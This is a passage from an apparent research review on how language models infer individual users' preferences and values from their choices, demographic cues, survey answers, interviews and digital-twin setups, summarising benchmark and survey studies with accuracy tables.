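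Including people's characteristics clearly improved accuracy on three datasets, by about 15 points for London trips, 8 for beer and 7 for the Swissmetro. The London profiles said whether someone had a driving license, a car in the household or a free travel pass, and the beer profiles said how often people bought beer and what they usually paid. The credit card profiles contained only age, sex and income, and using them lowered accuracy by about 3 points. Richer profiles didn't always help, however. The profiles of American car buyers included daily mileage and attitudes to the environment, but they didn't make the prior more accurate.

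### Ranges that were far too narrow

The prior needs a spread as well as a center. For the Swissmetro data, the researchers got the spread by asking the language model for a plausible range for each amount. With those ranges, the method learned very little from the traveler's choices. The ranges had to be about 16 times wider before it learned as fast as it did with the standard spread.

In the earlier example of lower-emission purchases, people in the user's group paid €4 extra on average, with a standard deviation of €2 between people. An assistant that made this error and underestimated the standard deviation by a factor of 16 would put it at 12.5 cents. After three purchases averaging €8 extra, the right estimate is €6, but this assistant would have moved only from €4 to about €4.02. It would need 768 such purchases to reach €6.

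Testing only the first guesses would have missed the problem. Before any choices, the prior with the narrow ranges predicted 66.5% of Swissmetro choices correctly, compared with 62.5% for the standard prior. After six choices, the narrow prior's accuracy was slightly lower than the standard prior's (70% versus 72%), and its log-loss, where lower is better, was much higher (0.84 versus 0.62).

Asking the language model eight times and using the spread of its answers didn't work either. The answers vary because the model picks words partly at random, which has little to do with how much travelers differ from one another. The 16-fold figure comes from one dataset and one small model, so other models may be more or less overconfident.

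When the researchers combined the language model's averages for credit cards with an estimate of how much real customers vary, accuracy after 11 choices rose from 70.9% to 77.5%. This was nearly as accurate as a prior based entirely on the customer survey, which reached 77.9%.

### Choosing between lives

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues tested a much newer model, GPT-5.4, on choices closer to people's values. About 2,900 Americans read pairs of invented life stories and said which life they would prefer for themselves. One story, published as an illustration but not used in the test, follows Mia, a folk musician from Knoxville who tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis. The researchers varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. They told GPT-5.4 that it was an adult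 American and gave it the same pairs. The human results were still unpublished, so the model couldn't have learned them in training.

GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The correlation was 0.33 when the model answered directly and 0.36 when it reasoned first, compared with 0.22 between two people. The table gives these and other figures from the study as rates of agreement.

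| Basis for predicting a person's choice | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Another person's choice | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering directly | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, after reasoning | 68% |
| What most people truly prefer | 71% |
| The same person's choice four weeks earlier | 74% |
| What this person truly prefers | 85% |

The 71% and 85% figures depend on a statistical model of the answers. People gave the same answer only 74% of the time when they saw a pair again, and Abdel Haq and colleagues infer from this that people answer at random about 30% of the time. If so, a perfect guess about someone's true preference would match their recorded choice only 85% of the time. The researchers also estimate that, on average, 80% of people truly prefer the more popular life in a pair. GPT-5.4 picked the majority's choice in an estimated 86% of pairs when it answered directly and 92% when it reasoned, with a standard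 error of about 12 points on each figure.

A model can predict a person's choice more accurately than another person's choice does, without any information about the individual, by always guessing what most people prefer. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first life, 20% prefer the second, and nobody answers at random. Guessing the first life for everyone is right 80% of the time. Copying the choice of a random other person is right only 68% of the time, because that person may belong to the minority.

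Reasoning improved GPT-5.4's predictions but distorted its trade-offs. When the model answered directly, the value it placed on a longer life, relative to income, was 44% higher than the value implied by people's choices, a gap that could be due to chance. After reasoning, the gap was 126%, too large to put down to chance. Reasoning could therefore harm a method like *Agentic-Priors*, which relies on stated trade-offs, even when it improves predictions. However, the life study inferred trade-offs from choices rather than asking for them directly.

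### From most people to one person

Predicting the majority's preference on every pair can match about 71% of people's choices in the life study. Raising that toward 85% requires identifying who is in the minority on each pair. The researchers tried to help GPT-5.4 do this by giving it each respondent's age, sex, marital status and number of children. In a further version, they added the respondent's answers to eight questions about attitudes, such as the importance of a long life and willingness to take risks.

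| Information about the person | Correlation, direct answers | Correlation, after reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.326 | 0.356 |
| Demographics | 0.330 | 0.360 |
| Demographics and attitudes | 0.356 | 0.331 |

GPT-5.4 did use the demographic and attitude information. Adding it to the prompt changed the model's direct answers on about 18% of pairs, roughly twice as many as changed when it answered the same prompt again. Answers given after reasoning changed on about 20% of pairs. But with the information, direct answers were barely more accurate, and answers after reasoning were slightly less accurate. Either the facts had little bearing on the person's choices or the model drew the wrong conclusions from them, and the study can't fully separate the two. In both cases, the model's answers depended on the person's description more than the gain in accuracy justified.

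Hu and colleagues found something similar for whole groups. All five models they examined scored lower when predicting the answers of a particular group than when predicting those of the general population. Scores fell by about 10 points for groups defined by how religious their members were, and by 1 to 2 points for groups defined by age or sex. The researchers had picked questions on which groups differ most, so the drop would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

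A person's own choices can improve predictions much more than a description of the person. The life study never showed GPT-5.4 a respondent's other choices, but *Agentic-Priors* gave its Bayesian learner such choices. Three observed trips raised its accuracy on Londoners from 62% to 81%, and five observed purchases raised its accuracy on beer buyers from 48% to 74%. But in these tests the learner always predicted more choices of the same kind. Someone who drove on three trips will probably drive on the fourth, whether they love their car or live far from a station.

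## Tests that separate values from surface features

The reason behind a choice matters once the options change. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, even if that means waiting longer for an appointment. These doctors all happen to practice family medicine. An assistant that thinks the patient wants to understand the options and decide will recommend any doctor who explains things well. If it thinks the patient likes family doctors, it may recommend one who doesn't explain things well over a specialist who does.

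The patient's past choices can't show which assistant is right, because the explanations and the specialty always appeared together. Researchers call this *confounding*. Ashkinaze and colleagues confound a value with a surface feature on purpose, then separate the two and see which one a model follows.

### One trial

In each trial, an invented user chooses between AI agents. The values are six moral duties adapted from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as honesty and avoiding harm, and five of Schwartz's values, such as tradition and security. The surface features are stylistic, such as formal or informal language. For example, a user might always choose agents that avoid harm and write formally over agents that are fair and write informally.

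In a trial printed in the paper's appendix, the user wants help with legal work. The first agent chosen organizes tasks to avoid pitfalls and regularly reports its progress. The agent turned down looks for mistakes in past decisions and reports only when necessary. Three similar choices follow, and then the researchers swap the reporting styles:

| | One agent | The other agent | User's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
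| Four examples | Avoids harm, reports often | Corrects past errors, reports only when needed | The agent that avoids harm, every time |
| Test question | Avoids harm, reports only when needed | Corrects errors, reports often | The model has to predict it |

A model that picks the agent that avoids harm over the agent that reports often has followed the value rather than the surface feature.

The researchers made 50 combinations of values and features for each of eight fields, including healthcare, finance and education. They wrote ten test questions for each of these 400 combinations and put each question after 5, 20 and 40 example choices, for a total of 12,000 prompts. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, the newest of which date from April 2025.

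The models followed the value in 30% of their answers, compared with 50% for a coin toss. All nine were below 50%, from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They followed it in 31% of answers with the fewest examples and 30% with 20 or 40. Larger models did no better. The smaller model followed the value more often in three of five comparisons between models from the same family.

The researchers also tried two changes to the prompt on a sample of the questions. The share rose to 33% when they told the models to go by the user's underlying values rather than shallow preferences, and no model gained more than six points. The share fell to 25% when they asked for a 50-word rationale before the answer. The rationales often mentioned the surface features, which may have led the models to rely on them more.

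### Two readings with equal support

The examples don't determine how the user would answer the test question, so the 30% is not an accuracy score. Suppose the value adds *v* to the user's liking for an agent and the surface feature adds *s*. In every example, the chosen agent has both, so it leads by *v* + *s*, and the choices give evidence only about that sum. In the test question, one agent has the value and the other has the surface feature, so the agent with the value leads by *v* − *s*. A user with *v* = 3 and *s* = 1 and a user with *v* = 1 and *s* = 3 would make the same choices in the examples and opposite choices in the test.

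In this experiment, different values could explain the same choices, so a model has to fall back on its prior about what usually drives people's choices. More examples didn't help because forty choices that fit both readings equally well favor neither. They wouldn't have helped a perfect Bayesian observer either.

More examples of the same choice could even be evidence against the value. People act on their values inconsistently, so a perfectly consistent record may have another cause, just as an unbroken run of train tickets suggested an employer's travel rule.

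The 30% is also a share of answers, not a degree of confidence. The models could reply only "Option A" or "Option B", so they could not indicate uncertainty. A model that gave the surface feature a slightly higher probability every time, and always chose the more probable option, would have scored 0%.

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) used the same design in an earlier experiment. GPT-3 models were shown positive film reviews labeled 1 and negative restaurant reviews labeled 0, then asked to label a positive restaurant review. A user could have meant the labels to mark either sentiment or subject, so the paper treated neither rule as correct and called the result a "feature bias". The models strongly favored sentiment over features such as the review's length or final punctuation mark. So language models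 don't always prefer the shallower feature, and the low figure in the newer benchmark needs a more specific explanation.

### Is the surface reading unreasonable?

People reward surface features in chatbot answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 29,347 ratings that 1,396 people gave to such answers on a 100-point scale. Among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.6 more points, and a similar increase in lists and headings with 1.9 more. The raters had also said how much they cared about seven qualities, such as factuality and safety. Text measures of those qualities explained no more of the variation in ratings than did five features that were not in the survey, such as length and formatting.

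Participants who said they cared more about a quality still gave higher ratings to models that other participants considered strong on it. Length may also be partly a proxy for substance, because people perceived longer answers as more informative. Even so, some evidence supports a model's prediction that someone choosing between AI agents cares about style.

Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the value-aligned choice isn't always reasonable, since values are harder to see than surface features and don't always guide choices. The case for relying on values is stronger when an assistant gives advice. The researchers follow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in treating values as desires that people, on reflection, want to have. The patient would probably, on reflection, give up the family doctor before the explanation, and an assistant has reason to serve the wish that the patient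 would stand by. Unlike a liking for family doctors, the wish for explanations also carries over to choosing a lawyer. But the researchers asked the models which option the user would be more likely to choose, and they kept the test questions in the same field as the examples, where the surface feature applied just as well as the value.

Even when instructed to follow underlying values, the models followed the intended value only 33% of the time. The instruction does not fully remove this ambiguity, because some of the surface features can pass for values. In one of the legal examples, the description of the chosen agent mentions that transparency may help prevent problems. A user who always picks such agents may care about being kept informed, which is close to the patient's reason for wanting explanations. A model could obey the instruction, decide that transparency is the underlying value,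 and pick the agent that reports often, but the researchers would count that answer as shallow.

### What people were and weren't asked

Ashkinaze and colleagues checked their materials with three groups of people. One group judged whether differences between options reflected deep values or shallow preferences. When neutral ratings are excluded, their judgments matched the researchers' labels 91% of the time for the features in the final benchmark. Another group matched descriptions of agents to the values and features they were supposed to show, and was right in 98% of trials.

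The second group's task most resembled the models' task. Participants were told that a user prefers, say, avoiding harm to correcting past errors, and predicted which of two agents the user would choose. They picked the agent with the preferred value in 91% of 200 trials, but they didn't have to infer that value from the user's choices. The value and the surface feature also still appeared together in the options, as they had in the examples. Nobody gave people the task on which the models scored 30%, so we don't know whether people would do better. If most people also expected the legal user to want frequent reports, the models would be making an ordinary human guess.

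Ashkinaze and colleagues also gave the second group's task to language models, which answered correctly 95% of the time. Models can therefore usually identify which of two options fits a value when given the value. The researchers conclude that the difficulty is in inferring the value from a pattern of choices.

### Recognizing a value

A model that can't tell which value a situation expresses has little chance of inferring that value from choices. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested this recognition on its own in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*. They collected 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values, and asked models to rank the three values that best fitted each one. For example, a text saying that people should study and gain knowledge on their own expresses self-direction. They tested 21 models but excluded one from the pooled results because it often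 gave unusable answers. The other 20 put the reference value first 68% of the time and in their top three 89% of the time. The best, Gemma 4 26B, put it first 86% of the time.

The reference values came from two other language models, and the researchers kept only texts on which both agreed, so the texts are probably clearer than most. People also labeled every text. Their individual labels matched the reference 78% of the time, but they had a guide with definitions and examples, while the models were given only the names of the values. Two people labeling the same text agreed 62% of the time.

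Experts also disagree about which values are at stake in real decisions. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026), eight physicians judged whether each option in 50 medical dilemmas promoted, violated or didn't affect each of four values, including the patient's autonomy. On average, two physicians gave the same answer 59% of the time. Most disagreements were about whether a value was involved at all.

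About half of the models' mistakes on the Russian texts went to a neighboring value in Schwartz's scheme, twice the share that their general labeling habits would have produced. Many of these confusions ran mainly in one direction. Models labeled 30% of the texts about universalism (concern for all people and for nature) as benevolence (concern for people close to us), but made the opposite mistake only 3% of the time. Climate concern belongs to universalism, so an assistant would need to recognize this kind of value in the train traveler.

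Such mistakes can't easily account for the 30%. A model that recognized the value 68% of the time, and followed it each time, would score 68% on the benchmark even if it followed the surface feature in every other case. The results for individual values don't fit this explanation either. Models followed tradition (51%) and universalism (42%) most often in the benchmark, but both were among the hardest values to recognize in the Russian texts. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, languages and definitions, but it suggests that the problem arises after recognition, when a model has to decide what the choices were about.

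The high figure for tradition may have a better reason. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, describe earlier research in which tradition was more strongly linked to people's behavior than benevolence, security or conformity. A model with a good prior would therefore give tradition more weight when explaining a person's choices. But when Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models how well each value predicts choices, the answers weren't clearly related to which values the models followed.

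### Breaking the tie

One choice that fits only one reading can show which reading is right, even when forty ambiguous choices haven't. If the patient once picked a cardiologist who explains things well over a family doctor who doesn't, the assistant would have good evidence that clear explanations matter more to the patient than the type of doctor. Si and colleagues tested this and other remedies on an instruction-trained GPT-3 model. Without them, the model followed the less obvious of two features in 31% of cases, about the same as for values in the newer benchmark. Including examples that fitted only that feature raised the share to 52%. An instruction naming the feature raised it to 55%, and an explanation after each example raised it to 64%.

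The instruction added 24 points there but only three in the newer benchmark. One likely reason is that Si and colleagues named the feature they wanted, while Ashkinaze and colleagues referred only to "underlying values", so the models had to infer which ones.

An explanation can also determine what a model learns in training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first trained one model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by a concern for affordability, and another on documents that explained them by support for America. It then trained both models on the preferences themselves, and each extended them in line with its own explanation. These were the models' own values, not a user's, but the cheese choices were as ambiguous as the patient's choice of doctors.

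Users sometimes explain their own choices. Chen and colleagues found that, in the chatbot ratings, people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave length less weight. But with a median of six conversations per person, none of the personal information the researchers tried improved predictions of a person's choices by more than 0.13 percentage points.

Newer models still have some trouble applying a preference to a new situation, even without a misleading surface feature. In *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), models saw a user's preference and then answered questions about a different situation where the reason behind that preference still applied. Several models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did better on these questions with a reminder than they had on the original preferences without one. The GPT-5 models also improved with the reminder, but still scored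 lower than they had on the original preferences without it.

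## Surveys of real people's values

In a survey of values, people say directly what they care about, which a researcher can't establish from their choices of trains or doctors. Each person also answers many questions, so the researcher can show a language model some of the answers and have it predict the others. The researcher can then have the model predict the same answers from the person's age, education and other demographic facts, with or without the answers it was shown before. The person and the questions stay the same, so any change in accuracy comes from the change in information.

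### Demographics and a person's own statements

The World Values Survey asks people in dozens of countries about topics such as religion, family, politics and trust. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) rewrote the survey's questions as first-person statements, such as "I don't believe in life after death". They had answers from about 93,000 respondents and tested models on 800 of those people. They gave a model 50 to 200 of a person's statements, the person's demographics, or both, and had it predict which statement the person would choose on each of 39 other questions.

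The table shows accuracy when the statements covered only broad positions, such as being satisfied or dissatisfied with life. The trained model is Llama 3.1 8B, which learned from other people's survey answers.

| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Random choice | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o, no information | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, demographics | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, 50 statements | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o, 200 statements | 63.5% |
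| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0% |
| Trained model, demographics | 67.4% |
| Trained model, 200 statements | 73.5% |

GPT-4o predicted a person's answers about as well from a demographic profile as from 50 of the person's own statements, and adding the profile to the statements made no significant difference. But even with 200 statements, GPT-4o did worse than a rule that predicts the world's most common answer for everyone. The comparison is a little unfair, since the rule uses survey results that GPT-4o didn't have.

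The trained model better shows how much each kind of information helps predict a person's answers. It beat always guessing the most common answer by about 2.5 points when given demographics and by 8.5 when given people's own statements. The statements therefore contained much more information about people's other values than their demographics did, and GPT-4o failed to use most of it. When the statements had finer gradations, such as "very" and "somewhat" satisfied, GPT-4o was more accurate with demographics alone (41%) than with 200 statements (36%).

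Accuracy also varied between groups. Jiang and colleagues divided people in 13 ways, for example by income or continent. They calculated the standard deviation of accuracy across the groups in each division, and averaged the 13 results to get an index. Llama 3.1 70B and one version of GPT-4o were both 63.7% accurate overall, but GPT-4o's accuracy varied more between groups, with an index of 2.9 points compared with 1.9 for Llama.

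This unevenness comes partly from the people surveyed. Llama 3.1 8B did best on respondents from Oceania, who all lived in New Zealand and were easier to predict because they gave more similar answers than people elsewhere. The model also contributes to the unevenness, since training it on answers from around the world raised accuracy by 18 points for South Americans, who had been the hardest to predict, compared with 13 points for Oceania.

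### The homogenization rate

Accuracy alone can't show whether a model is predicting a person's own values or those typical of their group. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure the difference. Seven models answered 55 questions from the World Values Survey for each of 1,000 respondents. The models answered with no information about the person, with a profile, or after a conversation.

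The profile stated six facts outright: age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. GPT-5 used the profile to write the user's side of each conversation, where these facts came up in passing. In one example, a 57-year-old clerical worker in Serbia asks which short courses would raise his pay fastest. A model can also pick up on cues that the user never stated as demographics.

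For each group, such as people with the same level of education, the researchers found the median human answer to every question. The *homogenization rate* is the share of people for whom the model's answers are closer to these medians than the person's own answers are. When the researchers replaced the model's answers with those of another member of the same group, the rate was about 50%, which they took as the human baseline.

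In the table, "fit" is the average correlation between the model's answers and the person's own across the 55 questions. The last column compares how far apart the model placed different groups with how far apart they really were, and a value of 1 means the two match.

| Model | Rate, profile | Rate, conversation | Fit, no information | Fit, profile | Fit, conversation | Group differences, profile |
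| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.0% | 19.5% | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.493 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.3% | 43.8% | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.540 | 1.03 |
| QwQ 32B | 66.9% | 52.4% | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.581 | 1.77 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.4% | 46.7% | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 1.40 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.8% | 40.0% | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 1.40 |
| GPT-5.1 | 80.8% | 32.4% | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.557 | 0.95 |
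| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83.2% | 71.7% | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.599 | 1.46 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that profiles make most models replace the individual with a group prototype, and that conversation partly reverses this.

### What a high rate means

A good forecaster who knew only someone's demographics would also have a high rate because, as with the choices between lives, guessing the group's typical answer is usually more accurate than copying a random member. If the forecaster guessed the group's median on all 55 questions, its guesses would be closer to the medians than almost anyone's own answers, so the rate would be near 100%. Copying random members would give a rate near the human baseline of 50%, but the guesses would be less accurate.

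Low rates are just as hard to interpret. A model that reproduced every person's answers would have a rate of 0%, because its answers would be as far from the medians as theirs. But a model can also have a low rate because its wrong answers are far from the medians. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had the lowest rate with a profile and also the worst fit.

This undermines the finding about conversations. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 80.8% to 32.4%, but its fit also fell, to below its level with no information. Its answers moved away from the group without moving closer to the person. The conversations could hardly have improved the fit, because GPT-5 generated them from demographic facts and not from the person's survey answers. The researchers also tried 80 real conversations, and three of four models gave answers further from the group averages than they had with a profile. This test measured only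 the distance from the group, so it's unclear whether the answers fit the people better.

The researchers also ran a permutation test, shuffling the group labels among people 10,000 times and recalculating the rate each time. If a model gave similar middle-of-the-road answers for everybody, the real labels would produce about the same rate as shuffled ones. For five of the seven models, including GPT-5.1, the rate with the real labels was significantly higher on all six attributes, which means these models' answers depended on demographics. A good forecaster's answers would too, so the test can't show whether a model gave demographics too much weight.

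The last column of the table is better evidence of stereotyping. A forecaster who guessed each group's median would put the groups as far apart as they really are. With profiles, four models exaggerated the differences between groups by 40% to 77%, so they were wrong about the groups themselves. GPT-5.1 slightly understated the differences, so its rate of 80.8% is weak evidence of stereotyping.

The result for Qwen 2.5 7B also holds despite the objection. Its fit dropped from 0.599 to 0.550 when it had a profile. Extra information shouldn't make a good forecaster worse on average, so this model either misinterpreted the profile or gave it too much weight.

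In a small test, the researchers added to the profile a few statements based on the person's real answers, for example that the user strongly values family. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%, which is harder to interpret. The rise looks like stereotyping, because evidence about an individual should normally move a good forecaster away from the group's medians, particularly for unusual people. But many people value family strongly, so this information could also correct a bad guess and bring the model closer to both the person and the group. The fit would help to settle this, but the researchers reported only the rate. They call the test preliminary because it used one model, left the profile in the prompt, and drew on values that are linked to demographics.

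### Digital twins

A *digital twin* is a language model given extensive information about a real person and meant to answer as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share an article.

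To measure accuracy, the researchers divided the average error by the range of the scale and subtracted the result from 1. A twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. They also calculated the correlation across people for each outcome, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too.

| Information | Accuracy | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
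| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full set of answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

This correlation is a harder test than the fit in the homogenization study, which is measured across one person's answers to many questions. A model can get a good fit just by predicting high answers to the questions that people tend to answer high. GPT-5.1's fit was 0.584 before it was given any information about the person.

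The 500 answers improved the correlation but made no significant difference to accuracy. The contrast was sharpest for a measure of how little control people felt they had. Using the full set of answers instead of demographics raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. On a seven-point scale, the average error fell from 0.65 points to 0.56.

Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen using the example of two people who have similar demographics and rate themselves 2 and 4. Twins based on demographics predict 3 for both, so each is off by one point. Twins based on the full answers predict 3 and 5, which are also each off by one point but put the two people in the right order and the right distance apart. An error that is the same for everyone lowers accuracy but doesn't affect correlation.

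Such an error is easy to remove if some real answers are available for comparison. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) subtracted the average error on each personality question from their twins' answers. This removed most of the difference between the twins' and people's average trait scores, but it hardly changed how well the twins' answers distinguished one person from another.

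Variation in the twins' answers can also cancel out the benefit of a better correlation. If the twins are right on average, their squared error is:

error = 1 − 2*rk* + *k*²

Here *r* is the correlation between the twins' answers and people's, and *k* is the spread of the twins' answers divided by the spread of people's. Giving everyone the true average would produce an error of 1. The error is lowest when *k* equals *r*. With a correlation of 0.2, twins with a fifth of the human spread have an error of 0.96, slightly better than giving everyone the average. The error rises to 1.05 with half the human spread and 1.6 with the full spread.

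On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than people's. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that the answers stay too close to the model's defaults, and they propose measuring progress by how closely the twins match the human spread. While the correlation is so weak, matching that spread would be the wrong target for an assistant trying to predict one person's answers. It makes more sense for a researcher who wants a realistic simulated population.

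Language models don't do well at simulating populations either. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, had six models generate respondents with given demographics and measured how far real respondents were from the most similar generated one. They divided this distance by the distance between real respondents and their nearest human neighbors, so a score of 1 means the simulated people match real respondents as closely as another human sample does. On American data from the World Values Survey, the models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. Drawing each answer separately from the group's real answers scored better, at 1.16, even though that method ignores links between a person's answers. However, it had the advantage of using real answers that the models had not seen.

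Peng and colleagues also tested for stereotyping and concluded that the twins relied heavily on demographics. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of twins with full information differed by 0.132 on average from those of twins with only demographics, and by 0.252 from the real people's answers. But two sets of predictions from one model will often be closer to each other than to people's answers, because much in people's answers is unpredictable.

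### Interviews

Detailed personal information helped much more in a study by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking for their life stories and their views on society. The participants also filled in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted their answers to 150 of the survey's questions.

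| Information or method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Random choice | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions from demographics were barely more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer, and the interview raised accuracy by nine points. A paragraph people wrote about themselves didn't help, which is a discouraging result for assistants that keep only a few lines of notes on each user. But the full interview wasn't necessary. Accuracy was still 67.1% after a random 80% of the transcript was removed, leaving about 1,300 words on average.

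Like Jiang and colleagues, Park and colleagues also trained a smaller model on other participants' answers. It was right 62.2% of the time with demographics alone, about 3 points better than guessing the most common answer, and 75.2% of the time with interviews and surveys, about 16 points better. In both studies, demographics improved a trained model's accuracy by only 2 or 3 points, while people's own words or answers improved it by several times as much.

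An earlier version of this research became known for a higher figure. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* reports that the simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own two weeks later. Simple methods also do well on this ratio. In the current data, it is 87% for interviews, 76% for demographics and 75% for the most common answer. Three of the researchers later cofounded a company that develops such simulations.

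The newer model may explain part of the difference from the digital twins, although Peng and colleagues also got modest results with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The kind of information probably matters more. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that closely resembled interview questions, but the interviews still contained the answers to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. The twins had to predict reactions to new situations that their 500 answers often didn't cover.

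The interview study had a similar failure. Participants also played five games with real money, in which they made choices such as how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error in predicting their choices was 0.27 when it was given demographics and 0.29 when it was given interviews and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone produced an error of 0.28. The two-hour interviews about participants' lives and views apparently didn't help the model predict how generous they would be.

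Other studies also suggest that relevance matters more than quantity. When Zhang and Ma predicted answers to personality questions, the information most closely related to personality worked nearly as well as all the information they had. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) predicted Dutch people's answers on standard topics such as health, work and politics. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers with no information about the person, 50.7% with 34 background facts, and only 53.1% when it also had a summary of the person's earlier answers to one-off surveys and the most relevant of those answers.

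### Stereotyping and confidence with better information

Park and colleagues repeated the twin study's stereotyping test, but also checked which answers were right. When the simulation given both interview and survey answers differed from what demographics alone predicted, it matched the person 64% of the time, compared with 39% for the simulation given a short self-description. The accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted political groups was 7.9 points with demographics and 5.2 with the richer information. The consistency of people's own answers over two weeks also varied by 5.2 points between political groups, so the remaining gap may reflect differences in how steady their opinions are.

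They also compared the simulations with a statistical program trained on other participants' answers, which is a fairer standard than the full human spread. The program's predictions had 85% of the spread of people's real answers. The simulation given interviews and surveys had 87%, so its answers were no more uniform than the program's. The simulation given only demographics had 70%, which isn't necessarily too little. The program was also given people's survey answers, and predictions made without them should vary less.

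The richer simulation exaggerated how closely one attitude goes with another. Correlations between its answers to different questions were 1.74 times as strong as in people's answers, compared with 1.45 times for the statistical program. A model with this fault might infer a user's view on religion too confidently from their view on taxes. This resembles stereotyping, but the model groups the person by an opinion instead of by age or sex.

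For 200 participants, the researchers also had the model give a probability for every possible answer. These probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated, whether the model had demographics, the interview, or the interview and survey answers. The researchers then scored how informative the probabilities were, with 0 meaning no better than using the percentage of the sample that gave each answer, and 1 meaning perfect. The model scored 0.03 with demographics, 0.21 with the interview, and 0.28 with the interview and survey answers. With demographics alone, the model's uncertainty was about right, but its predictions contained almost no information specific to the individual.

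## Experiments that vary demographic cues

Users rarely give an assistant the full demographic profile that models received in the survey studies. They sign with a name, mention a hobby or write in a dialect while asking for something else. To test the effect of such a cue, researchers change only the cue and keep the request the same. For example, two simulated users might ask which bank to open an account with, one after mentioning beer and the other after mentioning clothing design. Replies vary by chance, but if they differ consistently over many repetitions, the cue must be responsible.

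Researchers can measure what the model assumes about the user or what it recommends. These can differ, as they did in the flight models, and a cue can change the recommendation even when the model hasn't inferred the user's group.

### When hobbies contradict a stated identity

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) ran 14,000 simulated conversations with three small open models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B). The user opened with a greeting, sometimes with a statement such as "I am a woman", and then asked for advice six times about food, drinks, hobbies or being teased. The 13 demographic groups covered four attributes: age (child, teenager, adult, older adult), gender (female, male, non-binary), race (Asian, Black, Hispanic, White) and socio-economic status (high, low).

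The researchers collected 404 items that earlier studies link to one of these groups, such as beer for men and miso soup for Asian people, plus a few neutral ones such as bread. They found no items linked to non-binary people. In some conversations, the items matched a different group from the one the user had stated. For example, a man might talk about clothing design.

The researchers used linear probes to detect the models' assumptions, as others did with the models trained on flights. They added the unfinished sentence "I think the gender of this user is" after a greeting and recorded the model's internal activity at that point. They then trained the probes to tell the groups apart, with "no information" as a possible answer. On greetings, the probes for the later layers were right every time. The researchers then added the same sentence at later points in the conversations and applied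 the probes again. The table shows how often the probes indicated each gender after the six requests.

| User's stated gender | Items linked to | Gemma: stated gender | Gemma: gender linked to items | Llama: stated gender | Llama: gender linked to items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woman | Men | 69.0% | 29.4% | 55.0% | 38.6% |
| Man | Women | 55.8% | 41.4% | 60.6% | 28.6% |
| Non-binary | Women | 37.1% | 59.8% | 89.3% | 1.0% |

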